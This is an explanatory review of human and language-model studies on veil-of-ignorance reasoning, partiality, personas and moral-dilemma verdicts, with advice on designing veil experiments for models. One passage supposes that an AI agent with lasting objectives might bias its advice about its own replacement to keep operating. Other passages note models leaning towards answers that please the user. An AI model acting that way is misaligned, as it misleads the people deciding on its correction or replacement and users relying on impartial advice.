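Their first study had 239 Italian participants with an average age of 28. Each person judged the accident behind a thick veil modelled on Rawls, then behind a thin one modelled on Harsanyi, and finally with no veil, from the position of either the passenger or a pedestrian. The researchers expected maximin to be more popular behind the thick veil and the utilitarian choice behind the thin one, and they expected people to protect themselves once they knew who they were.

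In two studies, the veil affected moral judgement, and personal involvement reduced utilitarian choices. The veil's effect also seemed to depend on the order in which people received the information. This makes it harder to attribute the effect to the veil alone, because someone who has already judged the accident twice may be reacting to those earlier answers as well as to the new facts.

### Choosing a principle with money at stake

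Participants in the 2019 and 2021 experiments had to imagine not knowing who they were. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, participants actually did not know their position in a tree-harvesting game. Each played with three computer-controlled bots that appeared to be other people. The four positions ranged from severely disadvantaged to highly productive, and participants expected a bonus for every tree they harvested.

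The participant chose between two principles for an AI assistant that would help with the harvest. It could collect trees for the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible, which in practice meant helping those who already had good fields. The control group knew their positions when they chose, while the veil group learned theirs afterwards. The five studies recruited 2,508 people in all, of whom 2,101 remained after exclusions. The odds ratios in the table compare the veil group's odds of choosing to help the worst-off with the control group's.

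| Study | What the experimenters changed | Participants analysed | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | Basic version | 209 | 9.3 (2.7–37.6) |
| 2 | Larger sample, preregistered | 776 | 2.6 (1.5–4.5) |
| 3 | Participants played the game in real time | 707 | 2.2 (1.2–4.0) |
| 4 | Participants knew the others were bots | 213 | 4.5 (1.4–16.8) |
| 5 | "Principle A" and "Principle B" replaced the descriptions | 196 | Not significant (*P* = .21) |

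The estimates from the larger studies are much smaller than those from the first, and are safer to use. In the trolley and ventilator cases, the veil moved people towards the larger total, but here most of the veil group chose to help the worst-off. They did so even though someone with an equal chance of each position would expect the most trees from an assistant that collected as many as possible. Earlier laboratory work on dividing wealth usually found the same tendency, although the groups that Frohlich and Oppenheimer studied preferred to combine a minimum income with some maximization.

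In Study 4, the veil still affected people's choices when the others were bots. It should have had little effect there if people chose to help the worst-off out of concern for others. Participants might have been protecting themselves against ending up with a bad field, or applying a habit of fairness where nobody could benefit from it. Attitudes to risk accounted for 8.9% of the variation in their choices, and mentions of fairness accounted for 29.8%. In an earlier experiment, Schildberg-Hörisch (2010) separated the two motives more directly and found that people behind a veil gave more priority to the worst-off when their decision affected others than when it affected only themselves.

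Study 5 used neutral labels for the principles. Participants could still see from bar charts how each principle distributed the trees, but they no longer read the word "disadvantaged", and choices made behind the veil did not differ significantly from the control group's. The word alone cannot have produced the earlier effects, because the control groups read it too. It may still have been necessary, if the veil works by making people think about fairness and the principle's description helps them do so. However, the study was small, and one non-significant result does not establish that the effect disappeared. Participants behind the veil still mentioned fairness more often than the control group did.

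After the harvest, the experimenters randomly assigned each participant a new position and asked which principle they would choose for another round. This choice was revealing for participants whose first principle had helped them but would now disadvantage them. Among these participants in study 2, 66% of those in the veil group who had chosen to help the worst-off kept that principle, compared with 30% in the control group. Of those who had chosen to maximize the harvest, only 29% of the veil group and 33% of the control group kept their principle.

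The researchers attribute this persistence to the fairness reasoning that the veil encourages, but some of it may come from differences in who chose to help the worst-off in each group. Some control participants presumably made that choice because they knew they were badly placed themselves, so they had no reason to repeat it once they were well placed. Nobody behind the veil could have chosen for that reason. The 66% is good evidence that these people had not simply chosen what suited their own position, but weaker evidence that the veil strengthened their convictions. In studies 4 and 5, the veil group was not significantly more likely than the control group to keep to its choice.

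### What would count as the same effect in a model

Veil reasoning moved people towards saving more lives or years of life in one set of dilemmas, and towards helping the worst-off at the expense of the total in another. A model that made the greater-good choice under every veil prompt would not reproduce this pattern, so an experimenter testing a model should predict the direction of the shift separately for each dilemma.

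Veil reasoning has a modest effect on human judgement. The ventilator studies found shifts of about 13 and 8 percentage points, and the second figure averaged a 29-point shift among the oldest participants with no shift among the youngest. Huang and colleagues calculated that they needed 1,276 people to have a 90% chance of detecting the effect they expected. Running a model that many times is easy, but the runs would measure only one model's response to one wording, so they could not replace testing a range of dilemmas and phrasings. If a model went from almost never choosing an option to almost always choosing it, that shift would be far larger than any in the ventilator studies and might mean that the model had treated the veil prompt as a request for that answer.

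The shift should also carry over to the ordinary moral question. In the second ventilator study, 77% of the veil group wanted the younger patient saved when they answered for themselves, but only 61% favoured this when they gave a moral judgement. The control group's figure for moral judgement was 53%. The effect was therefore 8 points, but it would have looked like 24 if the experiment had stopped at the veiled question. Many tests of models ask only the veiled question, so their results are more comparable to the 77% than to the 61%.

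Finally, the shift should not appear when the first question uses reversed odds, or when it leads to the same answer without equal chances. Ideally, the shift would also persist when the labels change. The harvesting study found no significant effect with neutral labels, so a model that failed only this test would not necessarily be doing worse than people.

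## Whether a model has any partiality for the veil to remove

In the second ventilator study, the veil shifted only the judgements of people over 30, who stood to lose if hospitals favoured the young. A language model has no such stake, since it will never need a ventilator. An experimenter therefore has to find out what partiality the model has, if any, before testing whether a veil prompt makes it more impartial.

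In the drug case, a model's partiality could come from four sources. The prompt can give the model a stake by telling it that it is David, the patient who needs the whole supply. It can assign the model a role, such as the hospital's lawyer, that gives it loyalties without making it one of the six patients. The user can mention that David is her brother, and the model may lean towards the answer she seems to want. Or training may have left the model favouring some groups of people, so that its answer depends on the patients' sex or nationality. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which verdicts shifted when only the protagonist's gender changed. Rawls and Harsanyi devised their veils to deal with stakes, and it is less obvious what a veil could do about the other three sources.

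### A judge with no place in society

By default, a model has no inherited wealth, family or citizenship to protect, and it loses nothing when taxes rise. Rawls tried to reach impartiality by taking identity away from the chooser, but people cannot really do this, since a rich person who imagines the veil has still lived a rich person's life. Neuman hypothesizes that a model might instead reach impartiality by learning from text about people in many positions without occupying any of them. Neuman calls this a "view from everywhere", in contrast to the philosopher Thomas Nagel's "view from nowhere". If the hypothesis is right, a model with no assigned identity is already close to Rawls's chooser, and a veil prompt would add little.

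Neuman gives four explanations of why a model's output might look impartial. Suppose a model recommends taxing high incomes to pay for rural clinics. It may be applying an abstract principle that protects the worst-off, whoever they are. It may be averaging the positions in its training text into a compromise. It may be repeating the dominant discourse of the lawyers, academics and journalists who write much of that text. Or post-training may have rewarded universalist language about fairness, inclusion and avoiding harm, which the model now produces regardless of the case. The recommendation could read the same under all four explanations, but only a model applying the principle would be reasoning as Rawls intended.

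Averaging might be somewhat impartial if everyone's views counted equally. Neuman concedes that they do not, and that nobody should picture the training text as "twenty trillion equally weighted votes". Affluent, literate people write more of it, English has a privileged place, and marginalized groups often appear only in descriptions by outsiders. A model's information about hunger and humiliation also comes only from descriptions.

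Some of the critics Neuman cites thought the original position was a poor guide even for people. Michael Sandel and Alasdair MacIntyre objected that its chooser lacks the attachments and shared purposes that make up a person. Susan Moller Okin and Carole Pateman argued that theories about independent people making a contract neglect care, dependency and power within the family. Charles Mills argued that the real social contract has often been an agreement to dominate other races, which a theory of free and equal citizens may fail to reveal. Amartya Sen thought that the search for perfectly just institutions distracts from removing obvious injustices. Iris Marion Young objected that an ideal of impartiality can let a dominant group present its own standpoint as everyone's. Her objection applies most directly to models, because a model trained mostly on that group's writing could do the same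 even if it has no interest to protect.

The abstract of Neuman's paper, labelled "Draft 2.0", describes data comparing people, base models and post-trained models on moral dilemmas, but the paper contains no such data, and no later version seems to have added them. The closest evidence comes from an earlier paper without a veil condition. *Amazing, They All Lean Left* (Neuman, Coleman and colleagues, 2025) gave twelve scales of political attitudes to the base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model. The post-trained version scored 11% more liberal on average, which fits the idea that post-training rewards a certain moral vocabulary. But that average depends heavily on a sexism scale, on which the two versions differed by 95% of the possible range. The average difference across the other eleven scales was about 3%. The base model also answered "strongly agree" to every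 item on the sexism scale, which may be a repeated pattern rather than an opinion.

### An identity in one line

A model that starts without a position can easily acquire one. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked models to pair each word in a list of good and bad words with one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini. On the public ChatGPT website, OpenAI's GPT-4o favoured its own name over Gemini's on 98% of the items. Through the developer API, where GPT-4o had no reliable information about which model it was, the figure fell to 53%, close to chance. Adding a line to the system prompt identifying it as ChatGPT raised the figure to 94%, while a line identifying it as Gemini lowered it to 0.2%.

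The preference followed whatever identity the prompt supplied. Lehr and colleagues found similar effects beyond word lists, when models evaluated job candidates and AI technologies. GPT-4o showed no preference when it lacked information about its identity, but telling Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to be neutral and unbiased left its preference unchanged. A veil prompt that leaves an assigned identity in place is more like a request for neutrality than real ignorance.

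Neuman expects the problem to grow as models become agents with lasting memories, jobs in organisations and long-term objectives. Even if it had no desire to survive, such an agent might give biased advice about its own replacement, because continuing to operate would help it meet its objective. A veil for that decision would have to hide whether the chooser will be a human or a machine.

### Dividing money with someone else

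Dividing money is a simple way to test whether a stake makes a model selfish. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve Board working paper, used a version of the dictator game in which Player A offers Player B a share of a pot. If B accepts, they divide it that way, and if B refuses, A keeps everything. A therefore risks nothing by offering zero.

The team tested mostly small models with public weights. One prompt asked the model to advise Player A. Another described the game in the third person and then told the model to act as Player A. A third addressed the model directly as a participant. The table shows the offers implied by the paper's regressions, as a share of the pot, for prompts that did not ask for a reason. Each model gave about 120 answers across all the versions.

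| Model | Advising Player A | Acting as Player A, third-person description | Acting as Player A, first-person description |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A selfish model would keep more for itself than it advised someone else to keep. Phi 4 came closest, offering 7 points less than it had advised in one of its two turns as Player A. The Mistral Small and Llama models did the reverse. They advised Player A to keep nearly everything, but in at least one version they gave away a substantial share when they were Player A themselves.

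A model may interpret a request for advice as a request for the winning strategy. The first-person prompt also makes the user Player B and describes a pot to be divided "between us", so a generous offer there could be an attempt to please the user. Cook and colleagues discuss this tendency as a likely product of post-training. It could explain why Llama 4 Maverick shared only in this version, but not why the Mistral models offered more under the third-person description.

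Cook and colleagues model this behaviour as a dislike of unequal outcomes. If Player A offers a share *p* of the pot and keeps at least half, the value of the offer to A is

(1 − *p*) − *α*(1 − 2*p*)

The first term is A's own share, and 1 − 2*p* is the gap between the two players' shares. Raising the offer by one percentage point lowers A's share by one point and narrows the gap by two, so A prefers an even split whenever *α* is above 1/2. The paper reports its estimates of *α* as logarithms, which convert to about 3.7 for OLMo 2, 1.5 for Phi 4 and 0.2 for Llama 4 Maverick. Most of the models were more averse to inequality than people typically are in similar experiments.

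The models' explanations give some reason to doubt that a concern for equality produced the offers. Phi 4 justified offering 40% on the grounds that people commonly accept offers of 40% to 50%. This makes sense in the better-known ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing, but here a refusal would have left Phi 4 with the whole pot. Gemma 3 defended its tiny offers on the grounds that the other player would probably take something over nothing, which is also reasoning suited to the ultimatum game. Both models may have been recalling that game instead of working out the one in the prompt.

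To make the game harder to recognise, the team disguised it while keeping the payoffs the same. In one disguise, a currency trader can offer an institutional buyer a discount on a position worth $100,000, and if the buyer declines, the trader sells at full price. The discount corresponds to the offer to Player B. Offers generally moved towards zero in the disguised versions, and those of the Llama 4 models fell to zero when the game became a currency trade. In a version with a landlord and a tenant, the baseline offers of OLMo 2 and Phi 4 fell from just over half to about 6%. However, Phi 4 still offered about half in one currency-exchange version, and Gemma 3 became slightly more generous in the landlord version.

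The models' written reasoning suggested that the disguise worked partly by leading them away from the academic literature. But a disguise can also change what is fair. Few people think a trader owes an institutional buyer half of a position, so a model could apply the same principle with and without the disguise and still give different answers. The results do show that the even split depended on the model treating the situation as sharing.

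The plain game is a poor choice for a veil experiment. A chooser with an equal chance of being A or B expects half the pot however A divides it, so even a slight dislike of risk favours an even split. Maximin favours the same split. Phi 4 and OLMo 2 already divided the pot roughly evenly. A veil could change the result far more in the currency trade.

### Roles that outweigh payoffs

In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) tested whether a role gives a model a stake to defend, such as profits for an industrialist or the climate for an activist. Copies of the same model played an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen in a game where each made one choice, such as whether to pollute or produce cleanly. Some copies received a persona describing their character's motives, while others received only the job title and an instruction to act strategically.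 Separately, some saw a full table of payoffs, while others had to infer the payoffs from a story.

In 12 of the 53 scenarios, it was a Nash equilibrium for everyone to take the environmentally harmful option, meaning that no player could gain by changing their own choice alone. The four models tested almost never reached this outcome with personas, even when they could see the payoffs. Without personas and with the payoffs visible, Qwen2.5-7B reached it in 65% of runs and Qwen2.5-32B in 90%, while Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B never did.

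The personas therefore did not make the group pursue its members' payoffs more effectively. But the measure covers all four players at once, so it does not show that the industrialist gave up a profit. A single activist who insisted on campaigning would prevent the harmful equilibrium.

Manoranjan and Gaikwad interpret the Qwen results as models following payoffs once the personas are gone. The other 41 scenarios make this less convincing, because there the environmentally friendly outcome was the equilibrium, and a model that followed payoffs should have reached it. Without personas, Qwen2.5-32B reached it in 96.1% of runs when the payoffs were hidden but in only 16.6% when they were visible. The drop is this large partly because all four players had to choose correctly. If they chose independently and were equally reliable, each player's accuracy would have fallen from 99% to 64%. Even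 so, seeing the payoffs made the model worse at following them. The payoff table, together with the instruction to act strategically, may have prompted the model to behave selfishly even where that did not increase its payoff.

Personas had less influence in the dictator game. Cook and colleagues gave seven models 60 fictional identities and collected around 25,000 answers from each model. The identity accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but less than 6% of the variation in any other model's. Sometimes the identity changed the explanation more than the offer. As an accountant called Kathleen, Mistral Small 3.1 still offered 45% of the pot and attributed the decision to her professional values.

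### Taking sides in a quarrel

The clearest case of a model favouring its assigned position comes from everyday disputes. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) took 131 controversial conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Models rated each conflict from 1 (the narrator is strongly to blame) to 5 (the other party is strongly to blame). The researchers then told the models to imagine being the narrator or the other party. The table gives the average ratings across 100 randomly chosen personas.

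| Position | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---:|---:|
| Outside the dispute | 2.72 | 2.71 |
| Narrator | 3.30 | 3.83 |
| Narrator's opponent | 1.82 | 2.28 |

Both models shifted blame away from whichever party they were playing, by about 1.5 points on a four-point range between one side and the other. As a check, Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the two possible answers in the outside view. GPT-4o's average moved by 0.13 and Maverick's by 0.34, so answer order alone is unlikely to explain the shift.

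This looks like the self-serving bias that veil reasoning reduces in people, but the prompt asked the model to imagine being someone who already has a side, so it may simply be writing what that person would say. Maverick defended itself when placed in a quarrel, but when it played Player A in the dictator game with the user, it gave away more than it advised others to give.

Other work finds that the first person does not always make models more self-interested. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) asked eight models to judge whether an argument would change someone's mind. They were more accommodating when they played that person than when they judged as observers. *ABHBench* (2026) cast models as an android that might shoot, then rewrote the prompts so that they judged the android from outside. The change of perspective altered their decisions, and the paper concludes that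 third-person answers cannot stand in for first-person behaviour. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), changing the point of view affected four models' verdicts far more than surface noise did, although changing how the question was asked reversed the most verdicts.

Many veil prompts change the model's point of view as well as hiding its position. For example, "You will be one of these six patients" makes the model a participant in the case instead of an outside observer. If its answer changes, the new point of view alone could be the cause. A suitable control would place the model among the patients and tell it which one it is.

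### What a veil prompt could reduce

A veil prompt is most likely to remove partiality when the model has been assigned a side, because the prompt can replace "you are the narrator" with "you are one of the two people in this quarrel". An experimenter can usually get the same benefit by not assigning a side. The veil would be more useful for an agent whose job gives it a side, such as one negotiating for a company, when someone wants its opinion of what would be fair to both parties.

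If a prompt gives the model a role, the veil may contradict that role. A lawyer who argues as if she might turn out to be the other side's client is not doing her job, so the answer will depend on which instruction the model gives more weight. It is also hard to predict which way a successful veil should move the answer, since the personas in the climate game did not push models towards their own payoffs.

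Partiality towards the user is harder to remove with a veil of ignorance. The prompt can lead the model to consider that the user's brother is one of six patients, but the user will still read the reply. If post-training has taught the model to give agreeable answers, imagining that it doesn't know which patient it would be won't change that habit.

The veil also does not hide the patients' sex and nationality unless the prompt removes them. An equal chance of being each patient is a reason to count them equally, but a model that has learned to undervalue certain patients' lives may still do so when prompted to imagine being those patients.

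None of these experiments with stakes and roles included a veil prompt, so they show only where there might be partiality for a veil to remove. If a model judges a dilemma from outside, with no stake and no sign of favouring anyone, the veil may leave its verdict unchanged because there was no partiality to remove. An unchanged verdict would not show that the model had ignored the instruction or was incapable of impartial reasoning. If the verdict does change, the removal of self-interest cannot explain the change, just as it cannot for people judging the footbridge case.

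An experimenter can avoid some of this uncertainty by measuring the partiality first. For the Reddit disputes, the experimenter would ask the model to judge each case as the narrator and as the opponent, then repeat both with the veil added. The two ratings should move towards each other if the veil reduces partiality, and in the same direction if the prompt merely favours one answer.

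## How models' verdicts on moral dilemmas respond to impartiality instructions

No published experiment appears to have tested language models with the two-stage veil procedure that Huang and colleagues used with people. None seems to have compared models' answers to a sacrificial, medical or vehicle dilemma with and without an impartial-spectator instruction. In the most similar experiments, researchers tell models to follow a moral principle, such as fairness or respect for human dignity, but don't hide anyone's position.

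Two other studies come close to testing the veil on moral dilemmas. Dong, Ma and colleagues, in *Fairness Behind the Veil*, gave models surveys inspired by the veil, but on income, social mobility and migration. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) presents the self-driving car dilemma with either the model or someone else as the passenger. Adding a condition in which the model has an equal chance of being the passenger or any of the pedestrians would make this a veil experiment.

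### Ten framings of the trolley problem

In *Pull or Not to Pull?*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models 27 variations on the trolley problem. The models, from 2024 and 2025, included OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A system prompt told each model that it was an ethics expert and, in nine of the ten framings, that a particular philosophy guided it. The model had to answer "Yes" to pull the lever or "No" to leave it, and explain why. Each model answered once for each combination of problem and framing, for a total of 3,780 answers.

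| Framing | What it emphasizes | "Yes" answers | Explanation contradicts answer |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Default | Nothing | 66% | 8% |
| Fairness and equality | Distributive justice and impartiality | 67% | 6% |
| Utilitarianism | Consequences | 82% | 5% |
| Virtue ethics | Good character | 80% | 5% |
| Altruism | Other people's interests | 76% | 6% |
| Deontology | Duties | 63% | 14% |
| Egoism | Self-interest | 61% | 8% |
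| Safety first | Caution | 44% | 7% |
| Lawful alignment | Law and institutional rules | 37% | 7% |
| Familial loyalty | Obligations to loved ones | 31% | 9% |

Ding and colleagues describe only the fairness and equality framing in terms of impartiality. Utilitarianism also counts everyone equally, but it adds a rule to maximize the overall good. Altruism puts other people ahead of oneself rather than treating everyone alike.

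The fairness framing raised the average share of "Yes" answers by one percentage point, or about four answers out of 378. This small change could hide larger effects, because the average combines cases in which "Yes" means very different things. In the original problem, pulling the lever kills one person and saves five. In another, the trolley is heading for your best friend, and pulling the lever kills a stranger instead. In others, pulling the lever costs you your life savings or destroys the *Mona Lisa*. An impartial judge might pull the lever more often to save the five and less often to save the friend, and the two changes could cancel out.

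Individual cases suggest larger shifts in verdicts. When saving a best friend meant sacrificing five strangers, 81% of answers favored saving the friend under familial loyalty, compared with 13% under fairness. In a choice between a cat and five lobsters, 41% of answers favored saving the lobsters by default, compared with 81% under fairness.

However, these figures may be unreliable. According to the paper's appendix, the fairness framing shifted results from the default by almost zero at most across three test cases, including the cat and the lobsters, which contradicts a 40-point rise. With one answer from each of 14 models, every rate must be a multiple of about seven percentage points, so neither 13% nor 81% is possible. The main text also reports that models under the utilitarian framing never paid a bribe to save a life, but the appendix gives the rate as 41%.

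Ding and colleagues give the rates for each framing only as averages across models. The fairness framing could have moved Claude and Gemini in opposite directions, and the table would not show it. They do give figures by model for one change. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, the rate of "Yes" answers rose from 59% to 66% for Alibaba's Qwen and also rose by seven points for Gemini.

The framings differ in length as well as content, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the moral idea in each. The appendix describes the utilitarian framing as a single-sentence slogan and the virtue framing as a template with several rules, while the deontological framing contains a list that often forbids harming innocents.

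### Human dignity against the number of lives

In *Human Realignment*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025) tested fewer instructions but repeated each question many more times. They wanted to know whether a legislator could make a model apply the law's values instead of its own. They collected 65,575 decisions on 41 dilemmas from three OpenAI models: GPT-3.5 (2022), GPT-4 (2023) and the reasoning model o3-mini (early 2025).

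The models received either no moral guidance or one of three instructions. The first described human dignity as an absolute principle that forbids weighing lives against each other, regardless of how many a decision would save. The second described dignity as a flexible boundary and instructed the model to give weight to saving a far greater number of lives. The third was to save as many lives as possible. The table shows how often GPT-4 and o3-mini chose to sacrifice the smaller number of lives.

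| Model and dilemma | No guidance | Absolute dignity | Flexible dignity | Most lives |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4, all 41 | 79% | 70% | 89% | 87% |
| o3-mini, all 41 | 76% | 13% | 73% | 82% |
| GPT-4, footbridge | about 6% | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| o3-mini, organ transplant | 28% | 0% | 24% | 100% |

Across all the dilemmas, the absolute dignity instruction barely changed GPT-4's verdicts, but under it o3-mini almost stopped sacrificing anyone. On the original trolley problem, GPT-4 chose to pull the lever under every instruction, while o3-mini never did under absolute dignity.

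GPT-3.5 mostly responded to the two dignity instructions by refusing to decide. It abstained in 24% of runs without guidance, 69% under absolute dignity and 80% under flexible dignity, but only 5% when told to save the most lives. Engel and colleagues count an abstention as a decision not to intervene, so a fall in GPT-3.5's greater-good rate may mean that it abstained more often rather than that it came to favour the one over the five. It never chose to push the man off the footbridge under any of the three instructions, including the one to save the most lives.

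GPT-4's footbridge results are odd in another way. Without guidance, it abstained in about half of the runs, declined to push in another 44%, and chose to push in the remaining roughly 6%. Flexible dignity raised the rate of pushing to 100%, higher than the instruction to maximize lives saved did. A principle that supposedly gives some weight to the man on the bridge should lead to less pushing than one that considers only numbers. GPT-4 may have taken the repeated statements that dignity is not absolute and that numbers matter as permission to push.

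GPT-4 also chose to cut up a healthy patient for organs in nearly every run, whatever the instruction, although it rarely chose to push the man without an impartiality instruction. The wording of the dilemmas may partly explain this. Engel and colleagues added a closing condition to dilemmas that were not trolley problems to make the answers comparable, such as "If you pull the lever, you will save five patients." A model that gave most weight to that line could have answered the ordinary trolley problem instead.

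All of these instructions are already impartial, so none of them tests impartiality. The absolute rule protects every person from sacrifice, and the instruction to save the most lives counts every person once. When o3-mini went from 82% under the instruction to save the most lives to 13% under the absolute rule, it switched from one impartial rule to another. A veil prompt could produce a similar shift. Engel and colleagues describe the veil as a basis for some versions of the utilitarian position, on the grounds that people behind it would probably choose to save the most lives. A model that has learned this association from similar writing could treat a veil prompt as an instruction to save the most lives, without working out what someone behind the veil would want.

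### How the baseline limits the shift

In Ding and colleagues' table of individual choices, every model pulled the lever in the original trolley problem, and every model also did so when this would kill four people to save five. Among more than 15 million human votes on the original problem, 73% were for pulling it. A veil prompt can't raise a rate of 100%, and its effect on a rate close to 100% may be too small to detect, which researchers call a ceiling effect.

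Suppose a model makes the greater-good choice in 95% of runs on one dilemma and 40% on another, and a veil prompt multiplies the odds of that choice by 1.4 in both, the same effect size as in people in the second ventilator study. On the first dilemma, the odds rise from 19 to 26.6, which raises the rate from 95% to 96.4%. On the second, the odds rise from 0.67 to 0.93, which raises the rate from 40% to 48.3%.

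| | 95% baseline | 40% baseline |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rate with the veil prompt | 96.4% | 48.3% |
| Verdict shift | 1.4 points | 8.3 points |
| Largest possible rise | 5 points | 60 points |
| Runs needed in each condition | about 3,400 | about 560 |

The last row gives the number of independent runs needed for an 80% chance of detecting each shift at the 5% significance level. An experimenter who used 100 runs per condition would probably miss both shifts, and would be wrong to conclude that the veil had no effect.

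Researchers with access to a model's probabilities can measure the shift in odds using the logit difference, which is the logarithm of the odds between two answers. Multiplying the odds by 1.4 adds 0.34 to the logit difference, whatever the starting odds. This measure works best when the model answers immediately. If it writes out its reasoning first, the probabilities at the end mostly reflect a conclusion it has already written down.

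Odds also allow a fairer comparison of shifts in opposite directions. Across the 41 dilemmas, o3-mini's rate started at 76%, so it had much more room to fall than to rise. It rose by 6 percentage points under the instruction to save the most lives and fell by 62 under the one on absolute dignity. The odds rose by a factor of about 1.4 and fell by a factor of about 20, so the limited room to rise cannot explain the whole difference.

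A high baseline can also make confusion look like a change of moral outlook. If a long veil prompt makes a model pick an answer at random in one run out of five, a baseline greater-good rate of 95% falls to 86% and one of 40% rises to 42%. An experimenter who averaged the two dilemmas would see the rate fall by 3.5 points and might conclude that the veil had made the model more protective of the individual.

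The baseline depends on how the experimenter words the question. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026), a replication of an earlier trolley study on OpenAI models, tried four wordings and observed effects of 69 to 100 percentage points. It concludes that no wording gives privileged access to what a model is disposed to endorse. The 95% in the example therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and a veil prompt needs to be compared with one that is otherwise worded the same.

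An experimenter might avoid the ceiling by using the footbridge or organ transplant dilemma, where some models rarely choose to sacrifice the one person. But a rise in that choice could reflect a weaker objection to killing. The vehicle dilemma has a different problem because the models in Ding and colleagues' study, unlike people, showed no self-protective bias for a veil to reduce. When pulling the lever meant sacrificing "yourself", every model did so under the default framing, whereas only 38% of the human votes in the study's table favoured it.

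The ventilator case from the human studies is more promising, because neither choice uses one patient's body to save the other. It would still need a pilot test, since a model that already always favours the younger patient would again leave no room for an impartiality instruction to increase that preference.

### Concern for everyone and harm as a means

*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) measures two parts of utilitarian thinking separately, using an adapted version of the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire psychologists developed for people. The *impartial beneficence* statements concern promoting everyone's good even when it requires personal sacrifice. One example is that it is wrong to keep money you don't really need if donating it would greatly benefit others. The *instrumental harm* statements concern hurting some people to help a larger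 number, such as accepting the deaths of innocent people as collateral damage.

Fifteen models rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7. Because models are sensitive to the order of the options, Marraffini and colleagues averaged the results over six versions of the instructions, some with the scale reversed. They repeated every question ten times at a temperature of 0.5 and let the models reason before answering. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and are now several generations old.

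| Respondent | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---:|---:|
| General public | 3.65 | 3.31 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 5.82 | 1.65 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.15 | 1.53 |
| Yi-6B | 5.37 | 3.72 |

Marraffini and colleagues conclude that most models strongly endorse impartial beneficence and reject instrumental harm. For the larger models, their table supports the conclusion about harm better than the one about beneficence. Ten of the 15 models scored significantly above the public on impartial beneficence, but many of these were small. GPT-4 was level with the public, and Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro were below it. On instrumental harm, nine models scored significantly below the public, and four gave answers too inconsistent to interpret.

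The two scores can move independently. Suppose a veil prompt raised GPT-4's instrumental harm score from 2 to 4 and left its impartial beneficence at 3.6. The model would presumably become more willing to push the man off the footbridge, and researchers who counted only greater-good choices would conclude that the veil had worked, even though the model was no more concerned about strangers than before. If the prompt instead raised impartial beneficence to 5 and left instrumental harm at 2, the model might recommend larger donations to distant countries and still refuse to push the man. That would be better evidence of impartiality, but it would not show up in the model's answers to the footbridge dilemma.

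The beneficence score is also an imperfect measure of impartiality. Someone who believes that everyone is entitled to keep what they have earned will disagree with the statement about donating money, even though that principle favours nobody in particular. The statements are also about personal sacrifice, and a model gives up nothing by agreeing with them. To address this, an experimenter could add cases where the model advises someone with a stake in the outcome and check whether its advice changes when the people swap places.

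*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), a study of groups of models, uses the same scale to draw this distinction. It also has two controls that would suit a veil experiment. The first is a set of dilemmas in which inaction produces the greater good, such as keeping quiet about a partner's betrayal to preserve a friendship. This helps distinguish utilitarianism from a general preference for intervening. The second is a set of non-moral questions that measures whether a model prefers one kind of reply.

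The reasons models give also separate impartiality from the number of lives saved. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* sorts models' reasons in 640 vehicle dilemmas into 16 types. It classes treating people equally and picking at random as deontological, and saving the most lives as consequentialist. Models relied more on deontological reasons when the two groups of people were the same size, and more on consequentialist reasons when one group was larger. This difference was greater in more capable models. An instruction to be impartial could plausibly strengthen either kind of reason, depending on whether the groups differ in size.

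Models that reasoned before deciding gave mostly deontological reasons, while those that decided first and explained afterwards gave more consequentialist ones. An experimenter who asks for reasoning first in the veil condition and an explanation afterwards in the control could therefore find different reasons even if the veil had no effect.

### Results from models of 2026

The available tests of newer models use other kinds of dilemma. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* reports on Philosophy Bench, which Benedict Brady built from 100 everyday conflicts, such as a sales executive demanding confidential customer data before a deadline. The models tested include Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.2. System prompts that favoured duties or outcomes changed Gemini's behaviour more than that of the other models. Across model families, prompts favouring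 duties had a stronger effect than those favouring outcomes, which resembles o3-mini's response to absolute dignity.

Gemini also refused more often after any moral instruction. A veil-of-ignorance experiment on such a model would have to report refusals separately, as with GPT-3.5. The benchmark's scores come from a majority vote of three models, two of which, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were also being tested. None of the benchmark's instructions told models to be impartial.

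*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) asked 19 model configurations and a group of people to choose who should receive a kidney: Patient A, who had never engaged in health-harming behaviour, Patient B, who had, or whichever of them a random draw selected. Among the people, 67.6% chose Patient A, and most of the others preferred the draw. Models from several families tended to prefer the draw, though Llama 4 Scout almost always chose Patient A. The models' preference for the draw persisted when the option was worded as "flip a coin" or "leave it to chance".

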